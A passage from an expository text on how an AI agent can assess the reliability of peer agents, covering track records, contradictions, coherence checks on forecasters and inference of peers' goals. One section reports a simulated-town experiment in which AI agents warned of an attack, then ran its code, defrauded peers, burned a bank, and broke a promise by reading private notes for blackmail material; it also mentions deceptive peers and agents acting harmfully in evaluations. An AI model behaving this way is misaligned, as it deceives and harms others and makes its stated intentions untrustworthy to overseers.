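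False advisers can also benefit from new names. In the TRAVOS example, a new adviser's claim about B counted as about 0.9 right reports and 0.4 wrong ones. A hundred new names repeating the claim would count as 93 right and 41 wrong, far more than the agent's own 25 reports, because discounting limits each adviser's influence but not the number of advisers. The peer behind a name can also change, for example when an operator replaces one language model with another, and the old record then no longer describes the current peer.

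Finally, a peer may be reliable in one domain and unreliable in another without any intention to mislead. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, give the accuracy of three small language models on three sets of problems:

| Problems | Gemma-3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.0% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Questions about a text | 12.8% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| Programming | 25.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% |
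| All together | 40.1% | 51.8% | 46.9% |

An agent with one score per peer would choose Phi-4-mini for everything, although it is the worst of the three at both mathematics and programming. Separate scores for each topic solve this, but leave less evidence for each score. If B's 25 reports covered five topics equally, each score would rest on only five. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same topic.

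### Σ-Mem: a record for each kind of task

Σ-Mem, which Feng and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids fixed topics by measuring how similar tasks are. It assists a central language model that has to choose among the answers of several peers. The central model converts each question into a list of numbers φ of length 1, whose direction represents the kind of task. For each peer, Σ-Mem keeps a table of numbers M (a symmetric matrix), which starts at zero. After each question it updates the table:

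M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, γ is a forgetting factor below 1, and η sets the size of each update. The peer's score for a new question is φᵀMφ, which is a sum over all past questions. Each right answer adds, and each wrong answer subtracts, an amount that shrinks with age and is proportional to the square of the past question's similarity to the new one. A past answer counts at 0.81 of its weight if the similarity is 0.9, and at 0.04 if it is 0.2.

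The system can use these scores alone, either to pick a peer before reading any answers or to weight the peers' votes. It can also have the central model judge whether to trust each peer's answer, while a trained component uses that peer's record to adjust the model's internal activations. Another matrix records which peers tend to be right on the same questions.

Feng and colleagues tested Σ-Mem with five central models from the Qwen family and the three peers in the table above. To simulate changes in the peers' reliability, they took 2,685 new problems and swapped the best peer's right answer with a weaker peer's wrong one in a given share of the cases where this was possible. For comparison, they gave each peer an ordinary Beta score, with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and no separation by task. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answers for the smallest and largest central models,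 first alone and then with Σ-Mem.

| Share exchanged | Beta score only | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.4% | 61.0% → 63.9% | 66.5% → 71.8% |
| 50% | 58.2% | 52.9% → 56.4% | 68.9% → 66.0% |
| 70% | 67.3% | 50.5% → 62.7% | 69.7% → 71.4% |
| 90% | 75.2% | 46.2% → 71.1% | 71.0% → 77.0% |

The advantage of task-specific records is clearest in the first row, where different peers are best at different tasks. With 90% exchanged, one peer gives most of the right answers whatever the task, and the plain Beta score beats Σ-Mem with three of the five central models. Always choosing that peer would have given the right answer 75.8% of the time.

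With 50% exchanged, Σ-Mem made four of the five central models less accurate. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory accurately recorded an ambiguous history. They may be right, but the central models could still tell many good answers from bad ones by reading them, and using the record led them to depart from that judgement. A track record is most useful to an agent that can't assess the answers itself.

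On six sets of questions outside the training domains, voting weighted by the peers' track records was right about 61% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a simple majority and 57.5% for the best single peer. Nearly all the gain over the majority came from one set of difficult reasoning problems, on which Gemma-3-4B was more than twice as accurate as either of the other peers. With the smallest central model, that set accounted for about 310 of the 315 additional right answers.

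After each decision, Σ-Mem needs an external label for every peer's answer, including the answers it didn't use. It cannot learn from the central model's own judgment of an answer. A benchmark supplies these labels, but a deployed agent often learns only whether the answer it acted on was right. Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions with labels from 5% to 100%, and accuracy rose with that share. Questions without labels added no evidence, while older evidence continued to lose influence.

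The same need applies to every score described here, including B's, which exists only because the agent later checked all 25 reports.

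## What a peer's contradictions show

An agent can use a peer's contradictions as evidence before it has checked any of the peer's reports, which it can't do with a track record. If a peer reports that a valve is open and also that it is closed, the agent knows without checking the valve that one of the reports is wrong.

How much the conflict matters depends on its form:

- Within one message, "open" and "closed" cannot both be right.
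- Over time, they can. The peer may report "closed" on Monday and "open" on Tuesday because someone opened the valve, or because it took a better look.
- Between word and deed, there may be no false statement at all. A peer can warn that a valve is dangerous, be right, and open it anyway.

(Equivocation is different again, because the recipients have to compare messages before anyone can see the conflict.)

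### From one contradiction to any conclusion

Classical logic cannot contain a contradiction. Suppose an agent stores both of the peer's statements and reasons from them:

1. The valve is open.
2. So the valve is open or the warehouse is on fire. (An "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. The valve is not open.
4. So the warehouse is on fire.

Every step is valid, and the same steps could prove any other claim, including that the warehouse is not on fire. Logicians call this explosion, and it means that an agent with one contradiction in its database can no longer distinguish what follows from its information from what doesn't.

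In the 1970s the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that take in reports they cannot check. For each statement, the computer records what its sources have said:

| Value | Some source has said it is true | Some source has said it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Told true | yes | no |
| Told false | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no |

"Not" swaps the two columns. An "or" statement gets a yes in the first column if either part does, and in the second only if both parts do.

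The valve now has the value "both" and the fire has "neither". "The valve is open or the warehouse is on fire" gets a yes for true because its first part does. "The valve is not open" also gets a yes for true. But the fire still has "neither", so step 4 fails and the contradiction about the valve doesn't spread to the fire. The agent can therefore no longer use step 4's pattern of reasoning automatically. It first has to check that the statement it is eliminating doesn't have the value "both".

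Belnap's logic keeps a contradiction from spreading but doesn't resolve it. For that, the agent needs to know something about how errors arise. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call one another and exchange everything they hold, with at most one transmission error in the whole series. Each agent starts with its own value, 0 or 1. It may hold 0, 1, both or neither as another agent's value, as in Belnap's table.

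Suppose P's value is 1. P calls Q, and an error turns the value into 0. P then calls R, who receives 1. After Q and R talk, both hold 0 and 1 for P. They can't tell which is right, but they know that the only possible error has already happened. If Q calls P again, the value must arrive intact, so Q can discard the 0.

Here the contradiction makes the peer's later messages more trustworthy, but it would make them less trustworthy if the peer's camera had come loose. Whether a contradiction raises or lowers the agent's trust depends on how many errors the agent expects.

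### Believing a peer only on some subjects

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should absorb information that conflicts with its beliefs. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) describes an influential approach called AGM, after its inventors Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The agent accepts the new information and keeps as much of its earlier view as it consistently can. Formally, it ranks all possible states of the world by plausibility and moves to the most plausible ones that fit the new information.

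Standard belief revision makes the agent accept every report in full. Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter's *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (2018) adds a step before the revision. For each peer, the agent sorts the possible states into groups. It trusts the peer to know which group the real state belongs to, but not to distinguish states within a group. When a report comes in, the agent keeps every group that contains at least one state fitting the report, and revises its beliefs with that weaker information.

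Suppose an agent believes that a valve is open and the fluid in the pipe is hot. It trusts a peer about valves but not about temperatures, so there are two groups:

- open and hot, open and cold
- closed and hot, closed and cold

The peer reports that the valve is closed and the fluid is cold. Only the group of closed states contains a state that matches this report, so the agent learns that the valve is closed. If it considers "closed and hot" the more plausible state in that group, it keeps believing that the fluid is hot. If the peer had reported that the valve was closed *or* the fluid cold, both groups would have contained a match and the agent would have learnt nothing.

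This also makes some contradictions harmless. If the peer sends "closed and hot" and a minute later "closed and cold", both reports reduce to "closed". But the method helps little when the peer contradicts itself on a trusted subject. No state fits "open and closed", so the agent has nothing to revise with. If the peer alternates between "open" and "closed" from day to day, the agent's belief alternates too.

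### How much a forecast should move

A peer that gives probabilities should change them when it learns something, so a change alone is not a fault. But if the peer expects tomorrow's evidence to raise its forecast on average, it should raise the forecast today. Today's forecast should therefore equal the average of the forecasts it might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

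This limits how much a forecast should swing. Successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the event itself. If the first forecast is p and the outcome eventually becomes known, the squares of all the changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, add up on average to

p(1 − p).

If a well-calibrated peer starts with a forecast of 0.2, the squared changes in its forecast should add up to 0.16 on average. One swing from 0.2 to 0.8 already adds 0.36. Because the total is never negative, a well-calibrated forecaster could reach 0.36 in at most 0.16 / 0.36, or 44%, of cases, so one swing is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Ten swings between 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 3.6, which such a forecaster would reach at most 4.4% of the time. The agent can calculate this before it knows whether the event happened.

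If the peer is a language model, the agent can also ask it the same question twice, with no new information in between, to see how much of a change in its answers may be noise.

A careful reasoner can look inconsistent for a while because it has just learnt something. Suppose a peer gives rain a probability of 0.3 and the cancellation of a match a probability of 0.2, where only rain could cancel the match. These forecasts are consistent. The peer then sees new radar pictures and lowers its forecast of rain to 0.1, but has not yet recalculated the probability of cancellation. Its forecasts now make the cancellation more likely than its only possible cause.

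### Rain 0.7, no rain 0.5

Stated probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A peer that gives a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1.

The traditional argument against incoherence is that it exposes the peer to a sure loss. If the peer means what it says, a ticket that pays €1 if it rains is worth €0.70 to it, and a ticket that pays €1 if it stays dry is worth €0.50. Someone sells it both tickets for €1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the peer loses €0.20 whatever the weather. (If its probabilities had added up to less than 1, the trader would have bought the tickets from it instead.)

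A peer could reply that it never bets. There is a version of the argument that doesn't need money. The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.5, measured by squared distance, is 0.6 and 0.4, which takes half the excess off each. Now compare the total squared errors of the two pairs, counting what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0:

| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
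|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The repaired pair does better by 0.02 whether or not it rains, so the agent can improve the peer's forecasts without knowing anything about the weather. The improvement is small, though, and applies only to the pair's total score. If it rains, the original forecast of 0.7 was better than the repaired 0.6.

The repair also treats both statements as equally doubtful. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know. If that is where the 0.5 came from, the agent should discard it and use 0.7 and 0.3.

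### Giving incoherent judges less weight

An agent that hears from several forecasters can go further and treat incoherence as a sign of carelessness or ignorance. Under coherence weighting, it repairs each judge's forecasts and then gives less weight to judges whose forecasts needed more repair. The table uses one simple rule, in which the gap is the distance of the judge's total from 1 and the weight is 1 / (1 + 10 × gap):

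| Judge | Rain | No rain | Rain after repair | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

With equal weights the repaired forecasts average 0.63. With coherence weights they average 0.72, because Anna counts for more than the other two together.

Research on this began with human judges. Predd and colleagues (2008) devised a way to combine forecasts from experts who are incoherent or skip questions. Their method finds the coherent forecasts closest to everything the experts said. Guanchun Wang and colleagues (2011) added credibility weights, including one based on coherence, and tested them on a large collection of forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters extra, related questions to reveal any incoherence. Both later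 studies reported better accuracy than a plain average.

Coherence weighting works as long as the judges who know more are also more coherent. But a liar can know more, give coherent figures and still mislead the group. Suppose Dan knows that rain is likely but reports 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain. His figures add up to 1, so he gets full weight. He lowers the group's forecast from 0.63 to 0.50 with equal weights, and from 0.72 to 0.47 with coherence weights. His effect is larger in the second case because the agent has reduced the influence of honest judges whose figures are less coherent.

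### Consistency checks on language models

Language models are easy to test this way because an agent can ask them as many related questions as it likes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them, as in the rain ticket example. One check asks about an event and its negation, and another asks the same question in different words.

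The study also tests a repair procedure called ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts a model's answers to make them more coherent and can run several times over. The table gives the share of checks that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, failed on questions drawn from news stories. The repair here used only negations:

| Rounds of repair | Negation checks failed | Paraphrase checks failed |
|---|---|---|
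| 0 | 43% | 27% |
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 2 | 22% | 23% |
| 3 | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 9% | 17% |

Four rounds removed most of the contradictions between an event and its negation. However, the first round made the model fail more paraphrase checks, so repairing one kind of inconsistency can temporarily worsen another.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports that forecasters that did better on consistency checks also tended to be more accurate, so the checks can help in choosing among forecasters before outcomes are known. A coherent answer can still be wrong, though, and the link with accuracy may weaken when forecasters adjust their answers to make them consistent. If a peer does this before sending its answers, the agent can't tell how inconsistent the originals were. The agent learns more by asking related questions separately, at different times, so that the peer can't easily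 adjust one answer to fit another.

### What coherence would say about B

Suppose that B's report 26 gives two probabilities, one that a machine part is sound and one that it is cracked. B's record has left the agent with three explanations that it considers equally likely. B may be as good as ever, it may have broken down, or it may be deceiving the agent. The agent also has a rough idea of how often a peer in each condition gives coherent figures:

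| B's condition | Chance of coherent figures | Probability if they are coherent | Probability if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as ever | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Broken down | 40% | 19% | 67% |
| Deceiving | 90% | 43% | 11% |

Incoherent figures would be strong evidence of a breakdown. Coherent figures would make a breakdown less likely but leave deceit as the leading explanation, because a deceiver would have good reason to make its figures consistent. If an agent had never considered deceit and gave the other two explanations even odds, the same coherent report would raise its probability that B is as good as ever from 50% to 67%.

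### Agents that gave a warning and then ignored it

A peer's words can also conflict with its actions. In September 2026 several news outlets reported an experiment in which AI agents recognised an attack, warned their neighbours and then fell for it. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, identifies the experiment as Emergence World 2, by the start-up Emergence AI.

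Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes how the experiment ran in eight copies of a simulated town, each with the same ten resident profiles. Seven of the towns each used a different model for all their residents, and the eighth used a mixture. Residents earned credits to pay for energy, and the simulation permanently deleted any that stayed at zero energy for 24 hours. All the residents of the Grok town were deleted this way within days, Inc. Russia reports, so only seven towns faced the planned attacks.

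The first attack began on day four. Messages led residents to a web page that promised free credits and supplied code for them to run. In all seven towns, according to Inc. Russia, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Qubit describes what some of them did next:

- In the Gemini town, one resident correctly named the attack within minutes. The same resident later copied the attacker's style to trick others out of money.
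- Another resident there used code from the page to raise its own bank balance. Three days later it burned down the bank, on the theory that this would create new money.
- In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.
- About 46 hours after the attack ended, a Gemini resident found the link in an old message and tried to open it again.

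Later attacks produced more such cases. On day ten every town received a forged memo about a plan to shut down advanced AI, including the towns themselves. In the DeepSeek town, agents established within three hours that no such law existed. Over the next five days, residents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 model calls, and 56 of those came from the agent that had published the correction. Its memory may have held both the memo and the correction, with nothing to mark one as cancelling the other. (The platform gives each agent three separate memory systems that persist over time, as Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, explain.)

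On day thirteen, the experimenters gave the towns a search tool for reading other residents' private notes. A Qwen resident announced that it would not read them because integrity mattered more, then read them six times, looking for secrets and blackmail material. A resident of the GPT town made a similar promise, and nobody in that town read anyone else's notes.

Emergence AI concludes that the agents' thinking and acting operated separately. It recommends building protection into the surrounding software instead of relying on the agents' judgement, for example by preventing them from running outside code or paying unknown accounts. Qubit points out that Emergence AI sells services built on this idea, though the company has also made its data public.

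There are possible explanations other than separate tracks. An investigator would open a suspicious link, and the resident that tried it 46 hours later said it was curious about the system's secrets. The agents may also have treated the town as a game. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests in which agents sometimes carried out harmful actions while cautioning against them in the "real world". One task was to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. An agent that believes it is in a test can give sincere advice about reality and act against that advice in the test. Its peers would still be wrong to predict its next action from its advice.

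The experiment can't show how often this happens. It had one town per model, so the difference between the Qwen and GPT towns may be chance. To predict from a warning whether a peer will open the link, an agent would need to know how often peers that gave a warning later opened it, compared with peers that gave none. A list of striking cases doesn't provide those rates. At the group level, *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of a social network, found that the reasoning individual agents gave might not match their collective behaviour.

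Even so, a peer that ignores its own warning may be worth listening to. The Gemini resident that identified the attack was right about the link, and an agent deciding whether to open it should have taken the advice. But the warning was not evidence that the resident could be trusted with money.

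## Inferring a peer's goals, beliefs and condition from its behaviour

To find out why a peer behaves as it does, an agent can list possible explanations, work out what each one predicts and compare the predictions with what the peer does. A track record shows only how often the peer has been right, and a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, so neither explains the behaviour.

The standard version of this is type-based inference, in which each possible explanation is a type. It has four steps:

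1. The agent lists candidate types and gives each a prior probability.
2. When the peer acts, the agent works out how likely that action was under each type.
3. It updates the probabilities of the types with Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior.
4. It predicts the peer's next action by averaging the types' predictions, weighted by the posterior, and chooses its own best response.

Suppose two delivery robots, the agent and its peer, keep meeting at a narrow doorway. The agent thinks its peer is equally likely to be patient or hurried. A patient peer gives way 80% of the time, and a hurried one 20%. If the agent goes first instead of waiting, it saves 10 seconds when the peer gives way and loses 8 seconds when both robots enter and have to back out.

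At the first meeting the peer has a 50% chance of giving way, so going first saves 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 second on average. The agent goes first, but the peer pushes on too. A hurried peer is four times as likely to do this as a patient one, so the probability that the peer is patient falls to 20%. The chance that it gives way next time is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32%. Going first would now lose 2.24 seconds on average, so the best response is to wait.

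Types can come from an expert, from earlier encounters or from an analysis of the task. According to Albrecht and Stone, the main advantage of using a list of types is speed, because picking from a list takes far fewer observations than learning a model from scratch. They cite experiments with a pursuit game in which the agent did well even when the peers' true types were missing from its list, as long as similar ones were on it. They also report that the prior probabilities assigned to the types can affect an agent's results for a long time.

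### Peer B with and without the possibility of change

Suppose the agent gives even prior odds to peer B being sound, and so right 90% of the time, or broken, and so right 30% of the time. Each right report multiplies the odds that B is sound by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and each wrong report divides them by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.

If B's type is fixed, its 19 right reports and 6 wrong ones give odds of

3¹⁹ / 7⁶ = 1,162,261,467 / 117,649 ≈ 9,900 to 1

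that B is sound. The order of the reports makes no difference to this figure. Four errors in the last five reports count the same as four errors scattered through the whole record.

Now suppose that a sound peer may break, with probability 0.02 before each report, and then stays broken. This is a switching model. The agent keeps the odds o that B is broken and changes them twice for each report:

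1. Before the report, it allows for a new breakdown, so o becomes (o + 0.02) / 0.98.
2. After checking the report, it divides o by 3 if the report was right or multiplies it by 7 if the report was wrong.

Starting from even odds, o is about 0.0103 after report 20. Allowing for a breakdown raises it to 0.031, and the error in report 21 raises it to 0.217, which is a probability of 18%. The table compares the two models from there:

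| Report | Outcome | Fixed types: odds that B is sound | Switching model: probability that B is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | right | 7,900,000 to 1 | 1% |
| 21 | wrong | 1,100,000 to 1 | 18% |
| 22 | wrong | 160,000 to 1 | 63% |
| 23 | right | 480,000 to 1 | 37% |
| 24 | wrong | 69,000 to 1 | 81% |
| 25 | wrong | 9,900 to 1 | 97% |

An agent with fixed types gives report 26 a 90% chance of being right. With the switching model, the chance is 32%.

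The last five reports are 7⁴ / 3, or about 800, times as likely from a broken peer as from a sound one. With fixed types this has little effect, because a peer that was broken at report 21 must also have been broken for the first 20 reports, which would make 18 right answers extremely unlikely. The switching model allows B to have been sound for those 20 reports and broken later. Under this model, the most likely time for the breakdown is just before report 21, with a probability of 56%.

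An agent that assumes a peer's type is fixed cannot detect that the peer has changed, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Five more wrong reports in a row would make the agent think B is more likely broken than not, but it would conclude that B had been broken from the start.

Including some chance of a breakdown matters more than its exact value. With 0.001 instead of 0.02, the probability that B is broken is still 58% after report 25. But including this chance also causes false alarms, because two errors in a row by a sound peer with a long good record are enough to raise its probability of being broken to 63%, the figure B reached at report 22.

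This switching model can't recognise a repair either, because a broken peer stays broken. If B failed for months and a technician then fixed it, the agent would need a long run of right reports to change its mind. Adding a 10% chance of repair before each report solves this, and lowers the probability that B is broken after report 25 only to 93%. (Forgetting old reports is a rougher way to allow for change in both directions.)

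### Peers that model the agent

A peer may also respond to what it believes about the agent. Even a patient peer may start going first at the doorway if it concludes that the agent always waits.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to settings with other agents. In a POMDP, an agent that cannot see the full state of the world keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation and chooses the action with the best expected result over time. In an *interactive* POMDP (I-POMDP), each possible state also includes a model of the peer, which can contain the peer's own beliefs, including its beliefs about the agent. The framework suits opaque peers because it assumes that the agent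 cannot observe the peer's model directly.

Without a limit on nested beliefs, the agent would have to consider what the peer thinks the agent thinks the peer thinks, and so on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore give each agent a finite level. A level-0 agent treats the actions of others as random noise in the environment. A level-1 agent models its peers as level 0, a level-2 agent models them as level 1 or below, and so on.

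One example is a two-player game with two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. On each turn, a player can open a door or lose 1 point to listen. A player who listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. The player also hears, with 90% accuracy, whether the other player opened a door and which one. Whenever either player opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again.

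Suppose the agent has heard two growls from the left. If the peer only listened between the growls, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 97%, and opening the right door is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. But if the peer opened a door between them, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, so the probability is only 85% and opening the right door is worth −6.5. Before it acts, the agent therefore has to estimate what the peer did.

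The agent can predict what a peer will do by working out what the peer is likely to believe. A level-0 peer that plans one turn ahead opens a door only when it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. After one growl it is about 85% sure, so it listens again. Two growls from the same side are enough to make it open the opposite door. If nobody has opened a door yet, the peer's two growls will match with probability 0.85² + 0.15², so there is about a 75% chance that it opens a door on the third turn. If the agent listens on that turn, it has a 90% chance of hearing no creak if the peer also listened, and a 5% chance if the peer opened a door. Hearing no creak therefore lowers the probability that the peer opened a door from 75% to 14%.

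Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With M models at each of l levels, the agent has to solve about Mˡ POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. Even one POMDP can be hard to solve. No efficient general method is known when the number of turns is limited, and no algorithm can find the best plan in every case when it is unlimited. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that the memory and computation required grow exponentially, and that an earlier method could handle only five agents in total unless the problem had some special structure. In one solver that *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) discusses, the size of the agent's belief grows exponentially with the number of turns the other agent plans ahead.

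Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to update beliefs by tracking a random sample of possible beliefs at each level. This doesn't reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare.

An agent also can't reliably predict a peer that reasons more levels deep than it does. Extra levels are therefore worth computing only if the peer is likely to respond to the agent. A simple type is enough if B only passes on camera readings, but if B sends errors only when it expects the agent not to check, the agent needs at least a rough model of B's expectations.

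### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

Inferring what a peer wants requires an assumption about how its goals lead to actions. An agent could assume that the peer always takes the best action for its goal, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal. The most popular alternative is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the formula:

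P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the peer, given its goal, and β sets how reliably the peer chooses well. At β = 0 the peer chooses completely at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose a courier takes a fast road on seven trips out of ten and a cheap road on the other three. If it wants speed, the fast road is worth 1 more to it than the cheap one. If it wants to save money, the cheap road is worth 1 more. With even prior odds, the odds that it wants speed are e^(4β), because it took the fast road on four more trips than the cheap one (7 − 3 = 4):

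| β | Chance of the fast road if it wants speed | Odds that it wants speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 30 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 3,000 to 1 |

At β = 0, the noisiest setting the model allows, every sequence of ten choices has the same probability, 1 in 1,024, whatever the courier wants. The model can then accommodate any behaviour, but the agent can learn nothing about the courier's goal from that behaviour. If the agent sets β too high, it becomes far too confident about the goal. Here β = 0.85 fits the record best.

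Even the best-fitting value of β is ambiguous, because doubling β has the same effect on the courier's choices as doubling how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. A careless courier with a strong preference for speed can therefore behave exactly like a careful one with a weak preference.

The Boltzmann model also assumes that serious mistakes are rare and that mistakes show no other pattern. If the courier's map leaves out the fast road, the courier will take the cheap road every time and, under the Boltzmann model, will appear to have a strong wish to save money.

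### Why behaviour alone doesn't separate goals from flaws

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), which many different pairs of planner and reward produce.

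Suppose a peer's reports are usually right. At least four pairs fit:

| What the peer wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To report the truth | Well, with occasional mistakes |
| To report falsehoods | So badly that it usually does the opposite of what it wants |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that produces exactly these reports |
| To send exactly the reports it sends | Perfectly |

Behaviour can't rule out any goal, because for every goal there is a possible planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since this holds even if the observer knows what the peer would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result showing that if the observer then tries to serve the peer's goal, whatever it does, there is a possible goal under which its loss is at least half the maximum.

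All four explanations in the table predict the same reports, so an agent that only wants to predict the peer's reports doesn't have to choose between them. The choice matters if the agent wants to help the peer, or if the peer's planning changes. If a technician improves the planning, a peer that wants to report the truth will make fewer false reports, but one that wants to report falsehoods will make more.

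The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can also generate it. A fitting explanation therefore can't be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour.
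2. "It wants nothing and follows this fixed rule" is a plain description of the behaviour with a few words added. It is therefore about as simple as any fitting explanation can be. The same is true of "it wants to do exactly what it does".
3. Two minus signs turn the truthful peer in the table into the one that wants falsehoods. One reverses the goal and the other reverses the planner, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

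These steps hold if the programming language can express operations such as reversing a goal in only a few words. Ordinary languages can, but someone could design a language in which the steps fail.

Steps 1 to 3 show that empty explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much more complex, but they argue for this without proving it. They point out that an accurate account of human biases needs a lot of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for reading goals from behaviour. These points are weaker for a simple machine, whose goal and faults may be easy to describe. But even then, the explanation with the goal reversed is nearly as simple as the true one.

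### What extra assumptions can add

People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable mistake, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They recommend looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let an algorithm infer the rest.

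A list of types already contains assumptions of this kind. "Sound" and "broken" both describe a peer B that is trying to report the truth, and the agent never considered a B that tries to report falsehoods and fails. Nothing in the 25 reports justifies leaving that type out, so the justification has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of who built B, why, and who pays for it.

If the agent knows how a peer's planning is flawed, the flaw can help it infer the peer's goals. Chan and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating people with known goals and biases. In one test, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an algorithm that knew how far ahead the driver planned tried to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead, the longest horizon tested, merged in much the same way whatever their preferences. Drivers that planned only three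 or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

(The percentages are geometric means, calculated from the reported log losses. A blind guess among four would be right 25% of the time.)

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems. For seven of them, goals were easier to infer from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a bias that exaggerated losses relative to gains.

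The advantage disappeared when the algorithm had the wrong model. If it treated biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one farther away. Under the Boltzmann model, this suggests that the small reward is worth almost as much to them as the large one.

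A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many cases the algorithm did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it used the Boltzmann model. It also did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Chan and colleagues supplied the knowledge of the planner that behaviour cannot provide. The results show that this knowledge can be useful, but each simulated person had only one clearly defined bias. A real peer may have several flaws, and an agent that sees only messages and actions may not know any of them.

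### When every hypothesis may be wrong

A posterior compares the types on the agent's list but doesn't show whether any of them fits the peer. Suppose a peer is right in 600 of 1,000 reports, and the agent considers only two types, a "sound" one that is right 90% of the time and a "broken" one that is right 30% of the time. If the agent starts with even odds, the odds that the peer is broken become 7⁴⁰⁰ / 3⁶⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁵¹ to 1. The agent is then practically certain that the peer is right 30% of the time, although the peer has been right 60% of the time.

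To catch this, an agent can test one model by itself and ask whether the peer's behaviour is too unusual for the model to be correct. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe such a test for a peer that may change its behaviour as the interaction goes on:

1. The agent records the peer's actions. At each step, it also draws an action at random from the probabilities that its model gives for that moment. This produces a simulated sequence to compare with the real one.
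2. It scores both sequences on how well they fit the model and takes the difference.
3. It simulates further sequences, 50 in most of the experiments, and calculates how far each one's score differs from that of the original simulated sequence. A curve fitted to these differences shows what to expect if the model is correct.
4. It divides the height of the curve at the real difference by the height of the curve at its peak. If the result is below 0.01, it rejects the model.

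On a bell curve, a ratio of 0.01 is about three standard deviations from the centre. A correct model would produce a difference that large about once in 400 tests, so the rule is stricter than a conventional 1% test.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores. The first compares the probability the model gave each chosen action with that of the most likely action. The second compares it with the probabilities of the other possible actions. The third measures how closely the overall frequencies of actions match the model's average predictions.

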